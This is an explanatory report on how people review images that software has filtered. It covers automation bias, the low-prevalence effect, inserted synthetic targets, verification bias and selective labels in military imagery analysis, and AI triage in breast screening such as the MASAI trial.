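One explanation for these omissions is that a bright mark captures attention whether or not the person wants to look at it. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment in which marks influenced people even after researchers told them to ignore the marks. But the students in their own study relied on text messages that didn't point to any part of the image, so attention capture cannot be the whole explanation.

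People may also stop searching too soon. They often do this anyway when targets are rare, and an all-clear message or a confirmed box gives them another reason to move on.

Some reliance on the software is reasonable, though both explanations treat it as a failure. In Patterson and Kunar's experiment, 20 of the 110 flagged images (18 percent) contained a cancer, compared with 10 of the 190 unflagged images (5 percent), so the odds of cancer were four times as high in a flagged image. Under the rule for setting a threshold, a reader should therefore demand stronger evidence before reporting a cancer in an unflagged image, and so will miss more of the cancers there. The data partly fit this account. Students were clearly less willing to report a cancer in unflagged images, but their d′, which measures how well they told cancers from healthy tissue, did not differ reliably overall.

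The flight experiment is harder to explain as sensible reliance. Students thought the aid announced only about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so they had good reason to keep watching the gauges. The attention they saved also did not make their joystick tracking any better than that of students without the aid. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring missed more events.

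*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The review found this in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. An analyst with hundreds of unopened alerts works under these conditions.

Even an analyst who relies on software sensibly can be misled about unfamiliar objects. An analyst who has checked 1,000 frames in which the software marked every visible truck and tank has good evidence that it finds trucks and tanks, but no evidence about how often it marks improvised launchers. The analyst may still reasonably feel that an unmarked frame is empty.

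### Looking first, showing doubt and training people

The most direct remedy is to have people search the image before they see the software's marks. This is standard practice in mammography, and Patterson and Kunar report that it gave the best cancer detection in an earlier laboratory comparison. But if searching first adds one minute per alert, 500 alerts take over eight extra hours, which is a whole shift. The analyst would then have to open fewer alerts, and might miss more targets at the bottom of the queue than they gained by searching first.

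Designers could instead show how uncertain the software is. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied less on software after hearing that it was more fallible. The Army researchers cite evidence that attention narrows less when software shows its confidence on a graded scale. But in Patterson and Kunar's own study, students distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better when the message read "present" than when it read "likely". A confidence score also appears only on things the software has marked, so a box labelled "truck, 60 percent" may make an analyst doubt the truck without making them look for a launcher 200 metres away.

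Training has worked better against commission errors. In a second flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka explained both kinds of error to some of them and told them how to avoid each. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce omission errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or adding a second crew member. This difference makes sense because people can check an instruction they receive, but nothing prompts them to check when one is missing.

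Holding people accountable has a mixed record. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an analyst's account of having searched the whole frame may be unreliable.

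Second readers can recover some misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had already annotated. They corrected 20 of the 52 readings in which the first reader had missed a cancer. They corrected a first-reader error, whether a missed cancer or a false alarm, in 19 percent of cases when they knew who or what had made the annotations and in 14 percent when they did not.

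The second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than an equally wrong one from a person, but mainly when the AI had marked healthy tissue. They also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. Telling analysts that a box came from software may therefore make them better at rejecting false boxes, but not much better at searching outside the boxes. A second analyst could search a copy of the frame without boxes, so that marks from the software and the first analyst don't steer both people to the same truck.

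## Rare targets and the insertion of synthetic ones

An analyst who searches the whole frame, with or without boxes, will usually find nothing, because most images contain no target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Searching simulated X-rays of baggage, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

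### Why people miss rare things

The leading explanation, from Wolfe and Van Wert, is that two thresholds shift when targets are rare. People need more evidence before calling something a target, and they give up searching sooner. An analyst might therefore look straight at a half-hidden truck and dismiss it, or move on before looking at that part of the image.

Fleck and Mitroff suggested in 2007 that people often see the rare target but press the "absent" button out of habit. When participants could correct their last answer, they no longer showed the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), Peltier and Becker note that they and another team could not reproduce this result, and that Mitroff later reported a low-prevalence effect. Habitual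 button-pressing may explain some misses in easy searches, but probably not most misses in hard ones.

Part of the shift is sensible, since the cost rule gives a higher threshold when targets are rare. Suppose that when half of the bags contain a target, a screener misses 7 percent of targets and stops 7 percent of harmless bags. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 bags if only ten contained a target and the screener's ability to tell those ten from harmless bags stayed the same.

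| Screener's threshold | Targets missed, of 10 | Harmless bags stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.7 | 69 |
| Raised until 30 percent of targets are missed | 3 | 8 |
| Set to make the fewest errors in total | 5 | 1 |

A screener trying to minimize total errors would miss more than the 30 percent of targets that Wolfe and colleagues observed being missed. The effect is harmful because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag.

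### Radiologists, screeners and game players

In North America, there are likely to be three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tests whether such rarity causes misses in a working clinic by comparing the same cases at low and high prevalence. The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases showed cancer.

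Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary of the study. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference. False alarms in the session did not send healthy women for more tests, so the radiologists had less reason to be cautious about reporting cancer.

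Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners. They searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, and only the fourth set contained many. They did better on that set and kept some of the improvement when threats became rare again in the fifth.

The largest body of data comes from a phone game, Airport Scanner, in which players search simulated X-rays for prohibited items. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of its trials. Of the game's 78 prohibited items, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players found those 27 percent of the time. The detection rate was 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.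 Each tenfold increase in an item's frequency raised its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Most players were presumably not professionals, and they had less practice at recognising the rare items. But the game measured the frequency of each type of item separately, so unlike the mammography study, it could show that a player who was finding plenty of common items could still miss the rare ones.

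### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1 to 30 percent of images contained a target with searches in which about half did.

They measured the shift toward answering "absent" with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two conditions by how widely people's results vary. The average was −1.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The minus sign means that people needed more evidence to answer "present" when targets were rare. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. For discrimination (d′), the average was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

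The shift was larger, by about 0.97, in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. People who are told hundreds of times that an image was empty learn how rare targets are. Without feedback, the effect sometimes disappears. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of blood cells in which neither experts nor novices became reliably more cautious at low prevalence unless they received feedback.

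The tendency to miss rare targets may be weaker among military analysts, who seldom learn straight away whether an image they passed over was empty. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for such jobs. But radiologists don't usually get immediate feedback in a clinic either, and they still missed far more cancers there than in the session where cancers were common, so a lack of feedback probably weakens the effect without removing it.

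The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a likelier cause, and argue that unpublished results would be unlikely to overturn such a large effect. This second argument is a good reason to believe the effect exists, but a weaker reason to trust the estimate of its size. The larger, more precise studies found the smallest shifts, so −1.80 may well be an overestimate. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

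Most of the low-prevalence conditions used a prevalence between 2 and 5 percent, and few were below 1 percent. Targets may be far rarer in a military search over a wide area. Larger gaps in prevalence produced larger shifts in the data, but nobody can safely extend that trend to one target in 10,000 images.

### Threat Image Projection

Airports make threats less rare by adding fictitious ones. Threat Image Projection (TIP) is software that takes a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and merges it into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It has to match the colours and edges of the two images so that the weapon appears to be inside the bag. When a screener flags the bag, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Many countries require airports to use TIP, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for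 X-ray Baggage Screening?*

In one study of screeners at work, TIP added threats to 4 percent of images (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). That rate is still low, but it is far higher than the rate of real bombs and guns. Screeners also look for other prohibited items, such as liquids, so they find something more often.

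Finding common targets of one kind may not help people find rare targets of another kind, however. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44 percent of images and a gun in 1 percent. The frequent bottles did not make people miss the gun less often. But when people were looking for any tool, frequent examples of one tool helped them find a rarer one.

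TIP also records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictitious threats that the screener flags. At many airports, a European Union regulation requires a screener whose rate falls below a minimum to take more training and pass a test before returning to work. Supervisors can calculate this rate because they know how many fictitious threats the software inserted, whereas nobody knows how many real ones passed through.

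Screeners' hit rate on TIP images averaged 88 percent at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, but it probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. When 51 screeners there judged 600 TIP images, they rated 34 percent as unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where nobody would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners rated 65 percent of images as unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was in a bag. Threats in unrealistic images should be easier to spot than a carefully hidden bomb.

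TIP can still show which screeners are better, since those with higher hit rates also do better on a certification test. It may also improve detection. Research cited by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, who study inserted targets in the laboratory, found that threat detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that had not. But TIP results from American airports are secret, so outsiders can't check how well those airports choose their images or how often they show them.

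The main drawbacks are that screeners spend time on fictitious threats and may learn to spot bad image editing instead of weapons. A military version could avoid some of the bad editing by using composite images that someone has checked in advance. Airports can use these only where screeners can't see the actual bag, and an analyst looking at a satellite picture can't see the actual field. However, an inserted launcher would create a danger that an inserted gun does not, because a commander might plan a strike on an empty field if the system failed to remove the launcher after the analyst responded.

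### Probe trials and catch trials

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether inserted targets help people find real ones. Students searched groups of letters for a T among similar-looking Ls, and 10 percent of the ordinary displays contained a T. In one block, the researchers scattered 50 probe trials among 250 ordinary ones. Every probe contained a T, and the computer circled it after the student answered. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the block included probes, and they made almost no false alarms.

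The next experiment added a second target, an O among Qs. When every probe contained the same target, students got better at finding that target but not the other. The more often a target appeared in the probes, the more students improved at finding it.

Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the probes changed where students looked without making them search more thoroughly. Students looked at about 17 of the 24 items in a display with no target, with or without probes. When probes were used, they looked first at items resembling the letter that appeared in most of the probes.

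In the fourth experiment, one letter appeared in 80 percent of the probes and the other in 20 percent. Students' hit rate for the first letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. The rise for the second, from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, could be due to chance. The benefit did not depend on feedback, but the hit rate for the less common letter rose slightly only among students who received feedback.

If these results carry over to satellite imagery, inserting synthetic tanks would help analysts find tanks but do little to help them find an improvised launcher. Becker and colleagues think that inserting a varied set of weapons might help people find weapons in general, because people can also search by category, but they did not test this. They also made their two letters as different as they could, while real weapons have more features in common.

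Chen and Howe obtained a less encouraging result with simulated mammograms. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe tried replacing one of the first two readers with catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. This halved the number of real images each reader had to read, leaving time for the catch trials, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

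The readers, mainly undergraduates, looked for pale discs with fuzzy edges, which stood for malignant tumours, and ignored discs with sharp edges. They seemed to find more tumours with catch trials than with the two-reader system. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and discrimination did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

The two studies are compatible. Becker's students almost never mistook an L for a T, so they could look harder for T's without raising false alarms. In the mammography experiment, readers often confused the background with a tumour, so greater willingness to report tumours increased both correct detections and false alarms. Chen and Howe also used a harder test, comparing catch trials with a second reader rather than with a person working alone. A camouflaged vehicle in a satellite image is probably more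 like a fuzzy disc than a letter, so inserted targets might lead military analysts to raise more false alarms.

Training and motivation may matter too. Chen and Howe cite two studies, one of airport screeners and one of laboratory staff who check for cervical cancer, in which short bursts of target-rich images improved participants' ability to tell targets from non-targets as well as their hit rates.

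Changing what people believe about their own performance can have an effect similar to that of catch trials. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some students that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers while most people missed 20 percent. These students then missed fewer cancers than students given no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling images with cancer from those without. In another of the team's experiments, students also missed fewer cancers after reading about the task's medical importance, a method that doesn't require supervisors to lie to their staff.

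### A richer queue and poorer discards

A filter changes how rare targets are for whoever looks next. The table shows the change for the earlier example of 10,000 image tiles.

| What a person searches | Tiles | Targets | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without a filter | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Alerts | 480 | 80 | 17% |
| Discards | 9,520 | 20 | 0.2% |

Targets are 17 times as common among the alerts as in the unfiltered tiles, so analysts should miss a smaller share of the targets that reach them. This is inferred from experiments in which people searched letters, baggage and mammograms. No published study appears to have tested it on military analysts using a real filter.

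The benefit may not extend to every kind of target. Suppose 78 of the 80 targets in the queue are trucks and two are launchers. Targets overall are common, but launchers make up only 0.4 percent of the alerts. The phone game suggests that people would still be prone to miss the launchers, particularly if the software labelled them as trucks.

A queue in which most items contain real targets could also make analysts too willing to accept alerts. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a summary of a baggage experiment in which 98 percent of images contained a target. People raised more false alarms than usual, although they did not answer "present" any faster. If nearly all of a military filter's alerts were real, analysts might become worse at rejecting the few false ones.

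In the discards, by contrast, targets are only a fifth as common as in the unfiltered tiles, and rarer than in almost all of the laboratory experiments. They may also be harder for people to see, since the software gave them low scores. A person checking the discards would probably find few of them.

The phone game gives a rough idea of how misleading such a check could be. If the checker found 27 percent of the 20 targets, or about five, the false omission rate would appear to be 0.06 percent instead of 0.2, and the filter's recall would appear to be 94 percent instead of 80. The 27 percent figure comes from rare types of item in a game, so it may be too high or too low for this task. But any targets the checker misses will make the filter look better than it is.

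Telling the checker to be more careful may not be enough. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students remove explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building. After training, the researchers told them truthfully whether to expect more explosive cylinders, fewer or about the same number. Students who then faced fewer removed more harmless cylinders than students who faced about as many as before. Their earlier experience still affected their choices despite the instructions.

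An analyst who spends a whole day on discards might likewise bring a high threshold back to the alert queue and miss targets there. Analysts who check discards in short spells straight after working on the queue could carry its lower threshold over and catch more targets, as the airport screeners' improvement after the target-rich set suggests. Chen and Howe note, however, that the effect of a target-rich block wears off within a few dozen images.

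Supervisors could also choose people who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that five measures, including visual memory and the ability to sustain attention, explained more than half of the variation in how well they searched for rare targets. The best single predictor was their performance on the same search with common targets, which takes far less time to measure.

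Another option is to insert synthetic targets into the sample of discards that a person checks. This would make targets less rare and measure how many the checker misses. If the checker found 40 percent of the inserted targets and two real ones, a reasonable estimate would be about five real targets in the sample. The estimate would be too low if the inserted targets were easier to see than the real ones, as many TIP images probably are. Inserting the targets before the filter would test the software as well, but whoever chooses them would have to include the kinds of object that the filter tends to miss, and may not know what those are.

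## Why missed detections produce no correction

When an analyst rejects a false alarm, the system can log the tile, the proposed label and the verdict. Engineers can use that log to count false alarms or retrain the detector. When a launcher scores below the threshold, no analyst opens the tile, so the system logs nothing. Engineers therefore get plenty of evidence about false alarms but almost none about missed detections, which distorts their estimates of recall and what the detector learns.

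### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this measurement problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive examination mostly to patients who have already tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and five of them have cancer. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent.

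But doctors checked three quarters of the abnormal scans and only a tenth of the normal ones. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that divides each count by the share of the group that doctors checked:

corrected recall = (a / p) / (a / p + d / q)

The numbers of cancers found after abnormal and normal scans are a and d, and the shares of those scans that were checked are p and q. Adjusting for the shares checked raises the count for abnormal scans from 50 to about 67 and the count for normal scans from five to 50, so recall falls to 57 percent.

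In the earlier example of 1,000,000 tiles, 55 of the 100 targets were among the 2,000 alerts and 45 were among the 998,000 discards. Suppose analysts check every alert and a random 1 percent of the discards, and recognise every target they see. On average they will find 0.45 targets in the discards, so recall will appear to be 55 / 55.45, or about 99 percent. Dividing 0.45 by the sampling rate of 0.01 gives 45 missed targets and the true recall of 55 percent.

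This works only on average, because nobody can find 0.45 of a target. A single check would give one of these results.

| Targets found in the checked discards | Chance | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 100% |
| 1 | 29% | 35% |
| 2 or more | 7% | 22% or less |

Over many checks the estimated number of misses averages 45, but no single check can give the right recall. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100 percent because it had found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered the figure to 70 percent.

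The correction also assumes that only the test result influences what gets checked. If analysts instead choose which 1 percent of discards to check by following informants' tips, they might find nine targets. Dividing by 0.01 would then give an estimate of 900 missed targets, 20 times the real number, and the estimated recall would be 6 percent.

### Selective labels

Engineers face a related problem when they compare a new detector with the old one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can study.

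D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. The company could easily test software that was stricter than its loan officers, because it knew whether the borrowers the software would have refused had repaid. But when the software would have approved applicants the officers had refused, nobody knew whether those applicants would have repaid.

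A unit can use its log of reviewed alerts to work out which targets a higher threshold would have hidden, but not which ones a lower threshold would have found. Comparing detectors raises the same problem. Suppose the old detector raised 2,000 alerts, and analysts confirmed 55 targets among them. A new detector also raises 2,000 alerts, of which 1,600 match ones already reviewed, including 50 of the confirmed targets. The other 400 are unreviewed and could contain anywhere from 0 to 400 targets, so the log can't show which detector is better.

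Statisticians can often correct for a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such methods often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. One reason is that some kinds of case may never get a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only on the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of getting one. A fixed threshold gives low-scoring tiles no chance of a label, so reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

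A randomised trial can solve part of the problem. In a 2025 paper that D'Amour discusses, Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial of two working systems can measure the difference between their errors without revealing the total for either. Suppose a unit randomly splits its tiles between two filters, and analysts find 60 targets with the first and 50 with the second. Both halves should contain about the same number of targets, so the first filter missed about ten fewer than the second, though nobody knows whether it missed five or 500.

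Rejected cases are easier to check in military imagery than in lending or bail. A refused loan has no repayment history, but a discarded image still shows whatever the camera recorded, and an analyst can label it later if someone has kept it. Labels are therefore missing mostly because staff time and storage are limited, except in signals intelligence, where privacy rules limit what analysts may read.

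### Retraining on analysts' verdicts

Suppose engineers retrain the detector each month on analysts' decisions. In the first month, the analysts confirm 55 targets and reject 1,945 false alarms. The 45 missed targets include ten launchers built on farm lorries, a type the detector has never scored above the threshold.

If the engineers treat the discards as empty ground, those ten launchers become training examples of background. They make up a tiny share of the data, but they are the only examples of their type, so retraining will probably lower that type's scores further. The detector also learns from the rejected alerts and raises fewer false alarms of the kinds it has seen. Next month a larger share of alerts is real, and the engineers have reason to think the detector has improved.

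Leaving the discards out of the training data instead can go badly wrong even if nothing in the world changes, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender starts by approving only a group that makes up 10 percent of applicants. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, so raising one group's score lowers the other's. If the model were trained on everyone, it would score the groups equally and the lender would approve both. Because it is trained only on approved loans, it gives the small group the highest score it can and the other 90 percent the lowest. The lender then keeps rejecting the larger group and doesn't find out that they would repay.

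Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the unlabelled cases and assuming the worst about them within a stated range. The resulting model stays within a calculable distance of the one that full labels would have produced, and that distance depends on how many cases lack labels and how wide the range is. In simulated lending, the method came close to training with every label. For the tiles, engineers might assume that between zero and one in 10,000 discards is a target. Even this narrow range allows for anything from no missed targets to about 100. They would need evidence from outside the alerts to narrow it further.

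Engineers can also use active learning, in which software picks the extra images that seem most useful and engineers pay people to label them. Zhang and Gong (2026) write in *Generative Verification* that nearly all such methods for object detectors rely on the detector's own output, so they overlook errors that it makes confidently. In Zhang and Gong's method, a second model independently examines the contents of each box that the detector draws. This improved detection on a standard photo collection by about one percentage point per round of labelling. But the second model can't recover a launcher that the detector missed, because there is no box to examine.

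It isn't public whether Maven's engineers retrain on analysts' verdicts. MeriTalk (2025) quotes the NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, as saying the agency was starting to train commercial models on "the corpus of NGA reporting". Those reports leave out whatever analysts never saw, though analysts who searched images by hand may have reported objects that a detector would miss. An agency can measure how quickly software processes images without knowing about any missed detections. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth called that speed the best measure of a year's progress and said delays had fallen by 80 percent in a year.

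### Sending sensors back to the same places

Alerts can also influence where sensors look next. Whitworth expected newer models to indirectly help direct collection, "because you have to understand where to look". If planners send more flights to places that produced alerts, those places will produce still more alerts.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a similar loop with an urn of coloured balls. One police officer covers two districts, each with its own colour. Every day a ball is drawn at random, and the officer goes to the district of that colour. The ball goes back, and if the officer discovers a crime, another of the same colour goes in too. If visits uncover crime 10 percent of the time in one district and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the rates are equal, the split of visits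 settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and luck.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because reports arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, where the busier district should get 57 percent of patrols. If only the officer's discoveries count, that district ends up with all the patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives it about 60 percent, which is close to the correct share. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

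A military version of the loop could start even if two places held the same number of launchers. Suppose a detector finds 55 percent of the launchers that flights pass over in an open valley and 50 percent in a wooded one. Planners start with 50 flights over each valley, then divide each month's 100 flights according to how many launchers the previous month's flights found. After a year the open valley gets 76 flights, and after two years it gets 91. The maps show far more launchers in the open valley, which seems to justify the flights.

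Ensign and colleagues correct for this by giving a discovery less weight the more often police visit its location. Begg and Greenes's correction uses the same idea. If planners compared launchers found per flight, the split would stay at about 52 to 48, and the small remaining gap would reflect the detector's weaker performance in woodland. Weighting fails if a valley gets no flights, because it then has no discoveries to weight.

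### How misses come to light

Analysts discover some misses later. A launcher that fires gives away its position, and analysts can search stored images for where it was parked the day before. Troops may capture a vehicle that triggered no alert, another sensor may detect it, or it may be easy to see in a later image.

Chinese surveillance balloons are a well-documented example. In February 2023 a US fighter shot one down after it had crossed the country. According to Axios' *Top general says U.S. failed to detect previous Chinese balloons* (2023), a defence official said that such balloons had flown over the continental United States four times before, three times under Trump and once under Biden. General Glen VanHerck led the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for airborne threats. He admitted that NORAD had detected none of the earlier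 balloons. In a briefing transcribed by Erickson in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), he explained that intelligence agencies had worked out afterwards, from other kinds of collection, that the balloons had come. The Washington Examiner's *Probing the gap* cites an April 2022 intelligence report about a flight during the Trump administration, which had ended 15 months earlier.

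NORAD's radars have a filter much like a detection threshold. VanHerck told reporters that operators set "velocity gates" that hide slow objects, according to DefenseScoop. FlightGlobal reports that other filters use size and altitude to stop wildlife and clouds from raising alerts. VanHerck didn't say publicly that these filters had caused the earlier misses. But after the 2023 balloon, NORAD re-examined its data and adjusted the filter to show slower objects with weaker radar returns, according to testimony to Canada's Parliament on openparliament.ca. The witness acknowledged that the change risked more false contacts from birds and dust, but thought it had probably helped NORAD detect several more objects in the following weeks.

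US forces shot down three of those objects, and the leading explanation was that they were harmless balloons, according to Good Morning America. NORAD had changed its radar settings because of one highly publicised balloon, which it had detected. But a single case couldn't show how many slow objects the radars usually missed or how many harmless ones they would now pick up.

The misses that are discovered also tend to involve objects that cause harm or attract attention. Suppose the 45 missed targets include five launchers and 40 supply trucks, and two of the launchers fire during the year. Engineers then have two examples of missed launchers and none of missed trucks. The other three launchers may have stayed hidden because their crews were better at camouflage, in which case engineers could learn little about them from the two examples.

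### When correction does happen

A miss produces some feedback if someone checks the discarded images, another source reports the object, or a later sighting leads someone back to the earlier image. At least one of these often happens in military surveillance, because several sensors may cover the same ground and many of them return to it.

Overlapping sensors partly worked in the case of the 2023 balloon. According to the Heritage Foundation (2024), other agencies warned NORAD on 27 January, a day before the balloon came within range of NORAD's ground radars, which then found it. Whitworth also wanted several overlapping sources behind each identification. But if analysts look for a second source only after the detector raises an alert, the extra sources can expose false alarms, not missed detections.

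Repeated passes help most when misses are random. If a detector has a 55 percent chance of finding any target on each pass, it finds 91 percent of them at least once in three passes. If it finds half of the targets 95 percent of the time and the other half only 15 percent, its average is still 55 percent, but three passes find only 69 percent. If the detector always treats a type of object as background, it will miss that object however many times the drone returns.

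Tracking over time can turn a later detection into a training label for an earlier miss. If the detector finds a launcher on Thursday and stored images show it in the same place on Tuesday, Tuesday's image becomes an example of a target the detector missed. This works only if someone kept that image and someone looks for it. It also produces labels mainly for targets the detector finds at least occasionally.

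Software can also learn to predict misses. *LFA* (2026) describes a monitor for self-driving cars that examines a detector's internal activity and flags frames in which the detector has probably missed something. To train it, the researchers needed images in which people had already labelled the objects, so they could identify the detector's misses. A military version would need its own fully labelled images, including discarded ones.

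Theorists call the general problem "apple tasting", because you find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that gets the true label only when it predicts "yes" and can choose which item to try next. If the family of possible rules is too flexible, the learner's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of items. For simpler families they grow much more slowly, in some cases roughly with the square root of that number. A learner can therefore do well without seeing every label, but it may have to predict "yes" on some doubtful items to learn their labels. A filter that shows analysts only its highest-scoring tiles never has them check the doubtful ones.

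## Machine triage of medical images

When a radiologist overlooks a cancer on a mammogram, the patient often finds a lump or falls ill later, and the diagnosis goes into a cancer registry. Researchers can then check how the software scored the original image and what the radiologist decided. This makes breast screening the best-measured case of people reviewing images that software has filtered.

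The usual, imperfect measure of misses is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the others were probably too small to see or had not yet appeared. The measure also leaves out slow-growing cancers that a radiologist misses and the next screening finds.

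Screening programmes want software for much the same reason as the Pentagon does. Britain has a 30 percent shortfall of clinical radiologists, which may reach 40 percent by 2028, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

### Order, number of readers and removal

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Software can change the order in which they read the images, reduce the number of readers, or exclude an image from human reading entirely.

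| What the software changes | Who reads a low-scoring image | Military equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The same people, but later | A ranked alert queue |
| Number of readers | One radiologist instead of two | One analyst instead of two |
| Whether anyone reads it | Nobody | A discard |

Researchers use the word "triage" for reordering the reading list, for using one reader instead of two, and for removing examinations from human review, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. With reordering, every examination is still read as long as the radiologists clear their list. Using one reader takes away a second chance to notice something. Only removal leaves some examinations unseen by any person. A review titled *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* calls removal "gate-keeper triage" and lists designs that removed between 20 and 70 percent of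 examinations.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested screening with fewer radiologists per examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening supported by a program called Transpara. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after reading the unmarked images.

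Lång and colleagues analysed data from the first 80,033 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the software group, 44 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. The table shows where the software group's 244 cancers were and leaves out 306 examinations that the program failed to score.

| Score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
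| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

If the program had removed every examination scoring 7 or below, radiologists would have read 76 percent fewer examinations and found six fewer cancers. But those six are only the cancers that a single radiologist noticed while knowing the score was low.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to call back a healthy woman for more tests, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. This approach uses the low-prevalence effect, but it could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer that the software has scored too low. The interval cancers were the best available test of whether that happened.

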